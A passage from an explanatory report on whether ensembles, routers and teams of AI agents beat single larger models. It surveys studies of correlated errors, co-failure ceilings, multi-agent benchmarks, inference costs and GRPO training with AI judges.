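- If α is 1 or less, every layer weakens the signal, and a deep tree ends up guessing.
- If α is above 1 but s is no greater than β, the tree beats its own members, but it is better to spend the tokens on a single agent.
- If s is greater than β, the tree wins once the budget is large enough to cover the cost of messages, and until its accuracy levels off.

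Liu and colleagues also prove that s can't exceed 1/2 for majority votes. If a single agent improves with an exponent of 1/2 or more, adding voters can't match that improvement.

The advantage can be small even when the condition holds. For example, with groups of five, an error correlation of 0.3, 100-token messages with a reliability of 0.9, and a β of 0.2, α is 1.45 and s is 0.23, just above β. The recommended budget under the theory is about 1,600 tokens per agent. A tree with four layers of voting has 625 agents and uses about 1.15 million tokens in total. If a single agent using that many tokens were right 60% of the time, the tree would be right just under 62% of the time. If the error correlation were 0.5 instead, s would fall to 0.16 and the single agent would be more accurate.

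Liu and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated votes and did not measure β, ρ or γ for real models. The limit on s also depends on agents passing only their votes to the aggregator. An aggregator that also reads the reasoning behind each answer might do better, as fusion did in some of the experiments described earlier. The theory is most useful for showing what a developer would have to measure before deciding to add agents.

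### When the larger model becomes cheaper

An example with invented prices shows how training costs and running costs combine. Suppose that a large model costs $300 million to train and 1 cent per answer. A smaller model costs $30 million to train and 0.3 cents per answer, but to match the large one it needs a pipeline that uses 15 times as many tokens, which costs 4.5 cents. After n queries, the totals are:

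- large model: $300 million + $0.01n
- small model with pipeline: $30 million + $0.045n

The totals are equal when n is $270 million divided by $0.035, or about 7.7 billion queries. The pipeline is cheaper for fewer queries than that, and the large model is cheaper for more. A service with a billion queries a day would reach that number in about eight days, while a specialist tool with a million a day would take 21 years.

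The large model also has to earn back its training cost before a better model replaces it, which takes about 21 million queries a day if it is replaced after a year. Falling prices also favour the pipeline, because most of its costs come later, while the developer pays to train the large model at the start. Epoch AI argues that the burden of inference costs may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls by a factor of 73 a year, although the estimates vary enormously.

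A customer who only buys access can leave training out of the calculation, because the developer has already paid for it. This is how OpenRouter's panel of cheap models could cost half as much as Fable 5. But prices are a poor guide to computation, since they include profit margins. In mid-2026, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $15 from Kimi K3, and the difference doesn't measure how much more computation Fable 5 uses per token.

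Developers with many users often do the opposite, using more computation in training so that each answer takes less. By the Chinchilla formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would match it if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more computation, but each answer would take half as much. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the size of models relative to the formula's recommendation has halved roughly every 15 months.

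Training the small model on the pipeline's outputs can change this calculation. In the example, the developer could spend $4.5 million running the pipeline on 100 million questions and another $5.5 million training the small model to give the same answers directly. If the small model kept the whole gain, it would cost $40 million plus 0.3 cents per answer, which is cheaper than the large model at any number of queries.

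Partial success would still help. If the newly trained model can handle three quarters of the queries alone, and the developer can tell which queries need the pipeline, the average answer would cost 1.35 cents. The large model would then become cheaper only after about 74 billion queries, nearly ten times as many as before. But the remaining quarter could be hard to reduce. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size fail to learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity.

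## Whether different models make different mistakes

In Liu, Kong and Pei's theory, extra voters help only if their errors are not too closely correlated, but they didn't measure that correlation for real models. Trask assumes it is low enough for different models' mistakes to cancel out. Several studies have tried to measure it, but their results are hard to interpret, partly because a faulty answer key can cause every model to be marked wrong on the same question.

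### The mathematics of voting

As mentioned earlier, five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that is the probability that at least three of them are right. There are ten ways to pick three right voters, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, which gives

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

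Voting would gain nothing if the voters always made the same mistakes, and real voters fall somewhere between that extreme and making mistakes independently. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this overlap with a state of shared failure, in which all the voters have a different error rate from usual. In a simple case, every voter would fail on the same quarter of the questions and be right 80% of the time on the rest, independently of the others, so each would be right 60% of the time overall.

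| Voters | Independent errors | Shared failure on a quarter of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 71% |
| 9 | 73% | 74% |
| 25 | 85% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With up to nine voters, shared failures do no harm, because the voters that share them are more reliable on the other questions. With more than nine, panels of independent voters keep improving, while panels with shared failures stay at 75%. A test with a small panel could easily miss this problem.

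Most questions have more than one possible wrong answer, so the result of a vote among models depends on whether the models that fail give the same one. If five models are each right 40% of the time, independently of one another, and all the wrong answers are identical, the right answer wins 32% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, two right answers are enough to win, and the right answer wins 66% of the time.

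### The co-failure ceiling

Some pipelines always return an answer that one of their members gave. A vote does this, and so does a router, which picks a model for each question. So does a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the cheap one seems unsure. If every member is wrong, these pipelines are wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, turns this into a limit. Let β be the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. Then

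accuracy ≤ 1 − β

and the most that such a pipeline can gain over the best single model is the share of questions that model gets wrong, minus β. If the best model fails on 10% of the questions and all the models fail on 4%, the gain can't exceed six points. A developer can estimate this from one set of graded answers before building anything.

Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, and Chen shows that this can't reveal β. Imagine three models, A, B and C, that are each wrong half the time. Two coin tosses decide whether A and B are wrong, and C follows one of two rules:

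- C is wrong when exactly one of A and B is wrong. The number of wrong models is then always zero or two, so they are never all wrong.
- C is wrong when A and B are both wrong or both right. The number is then always one or three, and all of them are wrong a quarter of the time.

Under either rule, any two of the models are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet a perfect router would score 100% under the first rule and 75% under the second. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote would score 25% under the first and 75% under the second, so a higher score for the perfect router doesn't guarantee a higher score for the majority vote.

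The ceiling does not apply to pipelines that can produce a new answer. An aggregator in a fusion can combine the correct parts of two wrong answers, and models in a debate can revise their answers. Chen counts debate among the pipelines under the ceiling, but the ceiling applies to debate only if the final answer is one that a model gave at the start. In the file-download problem, no model had given the final answer at the start.

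### Chen's figures and their correction

In June 2026, Chen reported how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same question. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, every model was marked wrong on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen concluded that the language models shared blind spots that correlations between pairs don't capture. In a smaller set of 18 models, all failed on 7.9% of programming problems and 12.7% of GPQA science questions with the answer options removed.

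Chen withdrew these figures in September after an audit. According to the study's website, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), all 17 maths failures were evaluation errors. One was a truncated answer, and the other 16 were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match.

| Test | All models wrong, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
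| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Programming | 5 of 63 | none |
| GPQA without options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

Some of the programming problems have more than one correct output, so they needed special checkers. Most of the ten GPQA questions made no sense without their answer options. Raters found the remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

The argument for the ceiling still holds, but on these tests the ceiling is close to 100%. The best model's score has also risen, so the higher ceiling doesn't leave more to gain from combining models. On MATH-500 the best score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, so perfect selection would now add 1.2 points, compared with 11.2 in the June figures.

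A co-failure rate near zero also means less when the pool is large, because only one model has to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its multiple-choice questions and concluded that the models collectively know the answers. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7%. The GPQA result does not have this guessing problem, but it rests on only 54 questions. If the true co-failure rate were 5%, a sample of that size would still contain no shared failure about 6% of the time. The result also depends on the judges. When an answer counted only if all five judge models accepted it, every model failed on the same four questions.

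### How similar the mistakes are

A large pool of models may usually include one with the right answer, but a vote can still fail if the others agree on a wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the MMLU exam, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 open models on a test with up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

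Models should pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because a good exam question includes a tempting wrong option. But the reason they agree doesn't matter for predicting the result of a vote. On the Colombian law questions, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

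*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If an event that everyone thought unlikely happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction, including those who reasoned well.

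On open-ended maths, models' wrong answers seem to vary more. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems separately and took the most common answer. On 60 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The last two figures may be unreliable, because the panel scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, while one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% on a sample of the same test in Chen's study. Something other than the models' knowledge, such as truncated answers or faulty grading, may have lowered the panel's scores.

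### Whether better models are more alike

If mistakes become more similar as models improve, combining models will help less over time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this in 130 models. They needed a measure that allows for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they are independent. The basic formula is

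similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If those two models matched on 91% of questions, the similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gave each option. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, even after allowing for shared developers.

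Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions, and that good models all give the true answer to them. These questions would make up 3 of every 50 recorded mistakes for a model that scores 50%, but 3 of every 10 for a model that scores 90%, which would share all three with other good models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a GPQA question on which all four models tested answered D but the key lists B. Both 2025 studies relied on the keys of public leaderboards. Checking those keys would require an audit like the one in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), where experts sorted apparent mistakes into real mistakes, grading errors and defective questions.

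However, errors in the answer keys can't explain most of the similarity between models' mistakes. Many of the models that Kim and colleagues studied were weak, so most of their mistakes must have been real, and they still chose the same wrong options far more often than they would by chance.

### Why models err alike

The most likely cause of these shared mistakes is shared training data, because every developer draws on much of the same public internet. Liu found that, on the GPQA questions the whole panel got wrong, the models had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. A model trained on different textbooks might have avoided the mistake, but few models are trained on different ones.

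Shared methods may also make models' mistakes more alike. Kim and colleagues found that, in the larger pool, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. Goel and colleagues found that accuracy and similarity were more strongly linked among models post-trained to follow instructions. Changing the architecture may not help much, since models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, were not a clear exception to the trend.

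Developers also train models on one another's outputs, and a student that imitates a teacher will probably copy some of its mistakes. That is one reason Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, although such training also happens between companies. In the data from Kim and colleagues, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so pairing them would have added almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

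These studies compare existing models, so they can't separate the causes. Separating them would require training models that differ in only one respect, such as their data.

### Knowing which model to trust

When models disagree, a router could in principle choose one that has the right answer. *ACAR* (2026) describes RouteLLM, which learns which model to use from people's preferences between answers, and FrugalGPT, which tries cheap models before expensive ones. Chen tested four routers with a pool of 15 models on a mix of maths and general exam questions. The best single model scored 92.3%, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%.

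None of the four routers clearly captured any of the 4.4-point gap. The simplest captured 9% of it, and its margin of error easily included zero. Two stronger routers did worse than using the best single model every time. GPT-5 mini, which saw each question with a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model for every question. Chen's explanation is that a question's wording gives little indication of which strong model will get it wrong. These results use the June grading, so the size of the gap may be wrong.

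The models' answers are a better guide than the question itself to which problems need more checking. In Liu's test, the four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and they were right on 99.5% of those. A pipeline can therefore ask two models first and call the other two only if the first two disagree. This gave the same accuracy as asking all four, 95.6%, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. But checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that all the models share.

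### Copies of the best model, or a mixed pool

A mixed pool usually includes some weaker models, and these can cost more than their variety is worth. Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right a fraction x of the time, all independently. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among the three is right with probability

0.9 × (1 − (1 − x)²) + 0.1 × x²

The vote matches the stronger model's 90% accuracy when the two weaker models are each right exactly 75% of the time. If they are right 70% of the time, the vote scores 86.8%, so adding them lowers accuracy. At 80%, it scores 92.8%. These figures assume fully independent errors. When the models share mistakes, the weaker ones generally have to be more than 75% accurate to help.

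That explains much of the 2025 result in which six answers from WizardLM beat a mixture of six models. Li and colleagues also ran a test that should have favoured mixing, with three small models that were best at general knowledge, code and maths respectively. They compared each of 13 mixtures with six answers from the specialist for each task, using the same aggregator. The specialist's answers scored highest on all three tests, although the best mixture came within 0.1 points on general knowledge and 0.8 on maths. When Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one, two mixtures scored higher than the single-model method, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. But the single-model method had an advantage here, because the specialist had already been chosen for it.

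The result changes when the models are of similar quality, such as OpenRouter's pair of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared a mixed group with repeated answers from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers and 0.42 between different models. With three answers on each side, the mixed group scored an average of 2.7 points higher. It led in all 60 data splits Chen tried, but the splits reuse the same questions, so they are not 60 separate confirmations. On MATH-500 the lead was 2.0 points, which is within the noise, and the June grading of that test was faulty.

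Liu reports a much larger advantage. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the four-model panel solved 70.0% with one answer from each model, while a vote among 32 answers from Qwen3-235B, one of the four, solved 43.3%. Some of the difference could come from the other three models being better at these problems. When Liu compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, the advantage of using different models was 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems. Liu also notes that the panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

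## Whether teams of agents do better on long tasks

The panels in these tests answered questions that a model can attempt in a single response. Building a web application or analysing a company can take hundreds of steps, and a vote can't combine their results. Developers use agents for such work. An agent is a model that takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, looks at the result and decides what to do next.

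### How long tasks differ from single questions

Agents can often divide a long task. One can read a company's official filings while another reads the news about it, so together they may finish sooner and cover more.

A single agent can also run out of space in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The window has to hold the agent's instructions, its earlier steps and the files it has opened. A subagent starts with an almost empty window and passes back only what it found.

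Tools bring in information that wasn't in the prompt. Tran and Kiela's argument for single agents therefore doesn't apply to a team whose members have opened different web pages, although a single agent with enough time could open them all.

Mistakes also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. A checker that catches and repairs half of the mistakes raises this to 61%. But each handover between agents is another step that can go wrong.

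### How a lead directs its subagents

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systems in which a lead agent directs subagents, an arrangement also known as orchestrator and workers. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, describe a version for software development. For an online shop, it would work roughly like this:

1. The lead reads the request and splits it into parts, such as a database, a server program and the pages that customers see.
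2. It works out which parts depend on others. The server program can't save an order, for example, until the database has somewhere to put it.
3. It gives each subagent one part, together with any earlier results that the subagent needs. Subagents with independent parts work at the same time.
4. Each subagent does its work in its own context and returns the result.
5. The lead joins the parts together and resolves any conflicts between them.

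The lead agent has to divide the work well at the start, when it has the least information about the task. If it doesn't specify a date format for two subagents, for example, their parts may each work alone but fail when the lead combines them.

### A comparison of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, agents worked independently, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In another, peers debated one another's work. The other two each had a lead agent with subagents, and in the hybrid version the subagents could also talk to one another.

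The researchers, mostly from Google and MIT, used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. These are the average success rates:

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
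| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead) | about 55% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | about 56% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | about 21% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (lead) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

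Kim and colleagues report the teams' results as percentage changes from the single agent's score. The changes range from +80.8% for financial analysis to −70.0% for crafting. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse.

The agents' records show why the two extremes differ. In financial analysis, one subagent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all three in turn and didn't get far with any of them. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, although only the agent that did the crafting was needed.

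The teams probably used more computation than the single agents, even though Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. They report that single agents achieved five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%). That couldn't happen if both used the same number of tokens, so the budget presumably left out some of what the teams read and wrote. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation.

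The tasks were also fairly short. A single agent took about seven turns on average, so it probably seldom ran out of context. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a team helps when a task is too long for one agent's context, which is one of the main reasons for using a team.

### The 45% threshold and the error figures

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results. It predicts that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tends to lower the score, because there are fewer failures left to fix and coordination takes as much effort as before. The prediction was correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and task set that they checked in software fixing and command-line work.

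If the threshold is real, it counts against the view that combining models multiplies the benefit of scale. A better model would score above 45% on more tasks, and the same team would no longer help it on those tasks. Teams would be useful only for tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

The evidence for the threshold is weaker than the 15 matches suggest. In office work, peer agents did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. Each of the 16 checks used only 20 tasks, so a single score has a margin of error of about 20 points. The 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the effect used to calculate the threshold was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement,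 not a universal principle.

The statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation among results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the researchers' measurements of coordination added almost nothing. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from it. But it had been fitted to other language models' results on the same tasks, so it mainly had to capture which arrangement suits each task, such as a lead agent for financial analysis.

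Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a lead to check their work held this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work the errors caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.2 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. The independent agents' poor scores suggest that the outputs need to be compared, but a simple vote might have done that as well as a lead.

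### A test on web applications

In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, used longer tasks and newer models in *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Other agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed. In the team version, the lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. Effort is a setting that controls how long a model reasons.

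| Model and effort | Setup | Score | Cost per application | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
| Sol, medium | team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| Sol, maximum | single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| Sol, maximum | team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Opus 5.5, medium | team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
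| Opus 5.5, maximum | single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was larger than chance would easily explain. That gain is a counterexample to a strict 45% rule, since Sol alone scored 77.6%. However, the share of tests passed is not quite the same as the share of tasks solved.

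A single agent might have made about the same gain for the same money. If Sol's score when working alone rose in a straight line with spending between medium and maximum effort, it would reach about 83.5% at $3.07, which is close to the team's 84.9%. Vals AI didn't test an effort level in between, so this is only a rough estimate.

The results don't favour replacing a stronger model with a team of weaker ones. Sol's best team scored 90.4% for $8.54, while a single Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored about the same for less than half the price.

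Most of the extra money was spent on rereading context. Each subagent's context holds the specification and its own work, which the system sends to the model again at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read 224 million stored tokens for a typical application, compared with 55 million for Opus alone. Opus's lead agent tended to send out builders and testers in successive waves, so the subagents spent much of the time waiting for one another. Sol's lead agent divided the application within minutes and ran the parts side by side, which saved about ten minutes at maximum effort.

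### How much faster a team can be

Computer scientists worked out long ago how much time extra workers can save. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a formula called Amdahl's law to agents. If workers can share a fraction p of a job and have to do the rest in order, then s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents can split 90% of a job among themselves, five of them can finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.9/5) ≈ 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. If they can split only half of it, five agents are at most 1.7 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than twice as fast.

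Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this with teams of up to five copies of a model on jobs made up of 20 small programming tasks. As the law predicts, teams saved the most time when most of the tasks were independent and almost none when most had to be done in order. On the mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

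Teams also worked faster when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. The typical speed-up was 1.36 with assigned tasks and 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so a self-organising team typically took longer than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files or started a task before anyone had finished the one it depended on. The typical self-organising team failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for a team with assigned tasks. Self-organising teams did lose less time to a slow member, because the others could take over its work.

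Amdahl's law concerns time, and a team can finish sooner without using less computation. Wu and colleagues varied the size of a development team from one agent to 32, and total tokens rose as the team grew. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but this doesn't make eight the best size, because the measure doesn't account for total tokens or the quality of the program.

A team of agents can still be worth using for its speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a project's progress depends on whichever is scarcer, its workers and computation or its means of dividing and coordinating the work. A developer with plenty of computation but a single agent can't use that computation quickly. A good team removes that limit, which is a different benefit from replacing a bigger model.

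### Sharing what each agent knows

When agents divide up a task, each ends up with facts that the others lack, and somebody has to combine them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something that the others didn't, and together these facts favoured the better one.

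Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the misleading majority of facts still misled most groups after discussion. Agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave way once the others agreed.

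Earlier studies found the same weakness in smaller models, and the result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can largely overcome it. This supports the view that scale and combination are complements. But even Mythos 5 scored about 15 points lower when the facts were split among four agents, so splitting them makes sense only when one agent can't hold them all.

Agents also have trouble working on the same files. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed roughly 900 changes to the program, but most conflicted with other changes and were abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly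 because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work.

Copies of one model also tend to produce similar ideas. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A team of copies can therefore explore fewer approaches than its size suggests.

### Shared work or separate attempts

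A developer with many agents could have them build on one another's work, or have them work separately and keep the best result. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compares these options on a task with a perfect outside check. Its system writes a program and a formal proof that the program does what it should. Software splits the proof into separate claims, and a subagent tries to prove each one. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects every attempt. If a claim appears to be false, its subagent can request a change to the program, and any proofs that still apply carry over to the new version.

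For a single agent working step by step, splitting the budget between two separate runs became better than continuing one run after only 22 model calls. For the team, using GPT-5, this point came after about 1,200. A single agent that hasn't succeeded after 22 calls may well be taking the wrong approach and is better off starting again, whereas the team keeps every claim it has already proved.

On a set of problems called Verina, however, the team usually did worse than separate agents. With Claude Opus 4.5, 16 separate agents with up to 32 steps each solved 74.1% of the problems. The team solved 66.7%, although it could use twice as many steps in total, with up to 128 subagents taking eight steps each. Separate agents also did better with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the team did better by two points with Gemini 3 Pro. The team's advantage may appear only on larger problems. The team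 verified Heapsort, a sorting method, with 357 subagents, after people had divided it into three parts.

Sharing work is unusually safe in Lean because a subagent can rely on a proved claim without rereading the proof. In most projects, an agent can't tell so easily whether another agent's work is sound, and a mistake in the shared version can spoil everything the others build on it.

In Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software, another agent judged every report, which was a less reliable check. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked alone, each searching an assigned place, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the software that the agents working alone had not been told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used roughly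 the same number of tokens per flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both would have been useful. A group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents worked together.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The most impressive result from a team of agents so far is in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version checked in Lean. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and that formal verification took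 another 17.

This run shows that a very large team can produce a correct result at the highest level of difficulty, and that coordination problems like those in Anthropic's game don't necessarily prevent this. A team can also save a great deal of time. The run used 880,000 agent-hours, which would have taken one agent about a century of continuous work.

The run can't show how much the agents gained from working together, because there was no comparison with a single agent, or with agents working separately, on the same model and budget. If each agent working alone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, and Lean could recognise a correct one, 10,000 separate agents would have had a 63% chance of success. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real agents probably did build on one another's partial results, but the outcome alone is consistent with either collaboration or many independent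 attempts.

ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then its newest public model, and put the cost of the computation in the millions of dollars. The run combined scale, computation at inference and a team of agents, so it doesn't show that one can replace another. To test the team's contribution, researchers could give groups of 10,000 agents the same model and the same number of hours on many problems, and let agents communicate in only half of the groups.

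The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem, and Buckmaster suspects that drafts entered into OpenAI's coding tool influenced the model. OpenAI denies having seen their work, as Live Science reported in September 2026. If the drafts did influence the model, the run would be weaker evidence of what the agents could find on their own.

The evidence from smaller projects has the same gap. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost about $20,000. Nobody tested whether one agent could do the same work with the same budget and a longer deadline.

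### Training models to coordinate

In nearly all of these experiments, developers used models without further training and told them in a prompt how to work together. Developers can also train a model to lead a team. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, and called the result an agent swarm. The lead model decides when to create subagents and which tasks to give them, and it can run up to 100.

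Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train only the lead agent and kept the subagents fixed. If both had changed together, it would have been hard to tell which of them was responsible for a right answer. A lead in training also tends to do everything itself, because it starts out poor at delegating and its early attempts earn little reward. Moonshot therefore gave a small extra reward for running subagents in parallel and phased it out during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on the quality of the result.

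On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, Moonshot reported that Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent that cleared old material from its context when the context filled up scored 74.9%, so about 14 points of the swarm's 18-point gain didn't require a team. Most of that gain may have come from giving the model more room in its context.

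## Whether models' judgements of one another work as a training signal

Training an agent to find an obscure fact is fairly simple, because a developer can store the right answer and reward the agent for matching it. An essay, a research plan or a mathematical proof has no stored answer to match, so developers often use feedback from an AI model, and how well that works depends heavily on the model doing the judging.

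### From a judgement to a change in weights

Most recent systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, often eight.
2. A judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives the answer's advantage.
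4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

Suppose that a model solves the chest problem eight times, and the judge gives a 1 to the only solution that reaches 595 and a 0 to the rest. The right solution's advantage is +2.47, and each of the others gets −0.35. If six solutions had received a 1, each would have had an advantage of only +0.54. Rare successes therefore change the weights most, but a rare wrong answer has the same effect if the judge mistakenly gives it a 1. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

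In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge only has to pick the better of two answers, not score them. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

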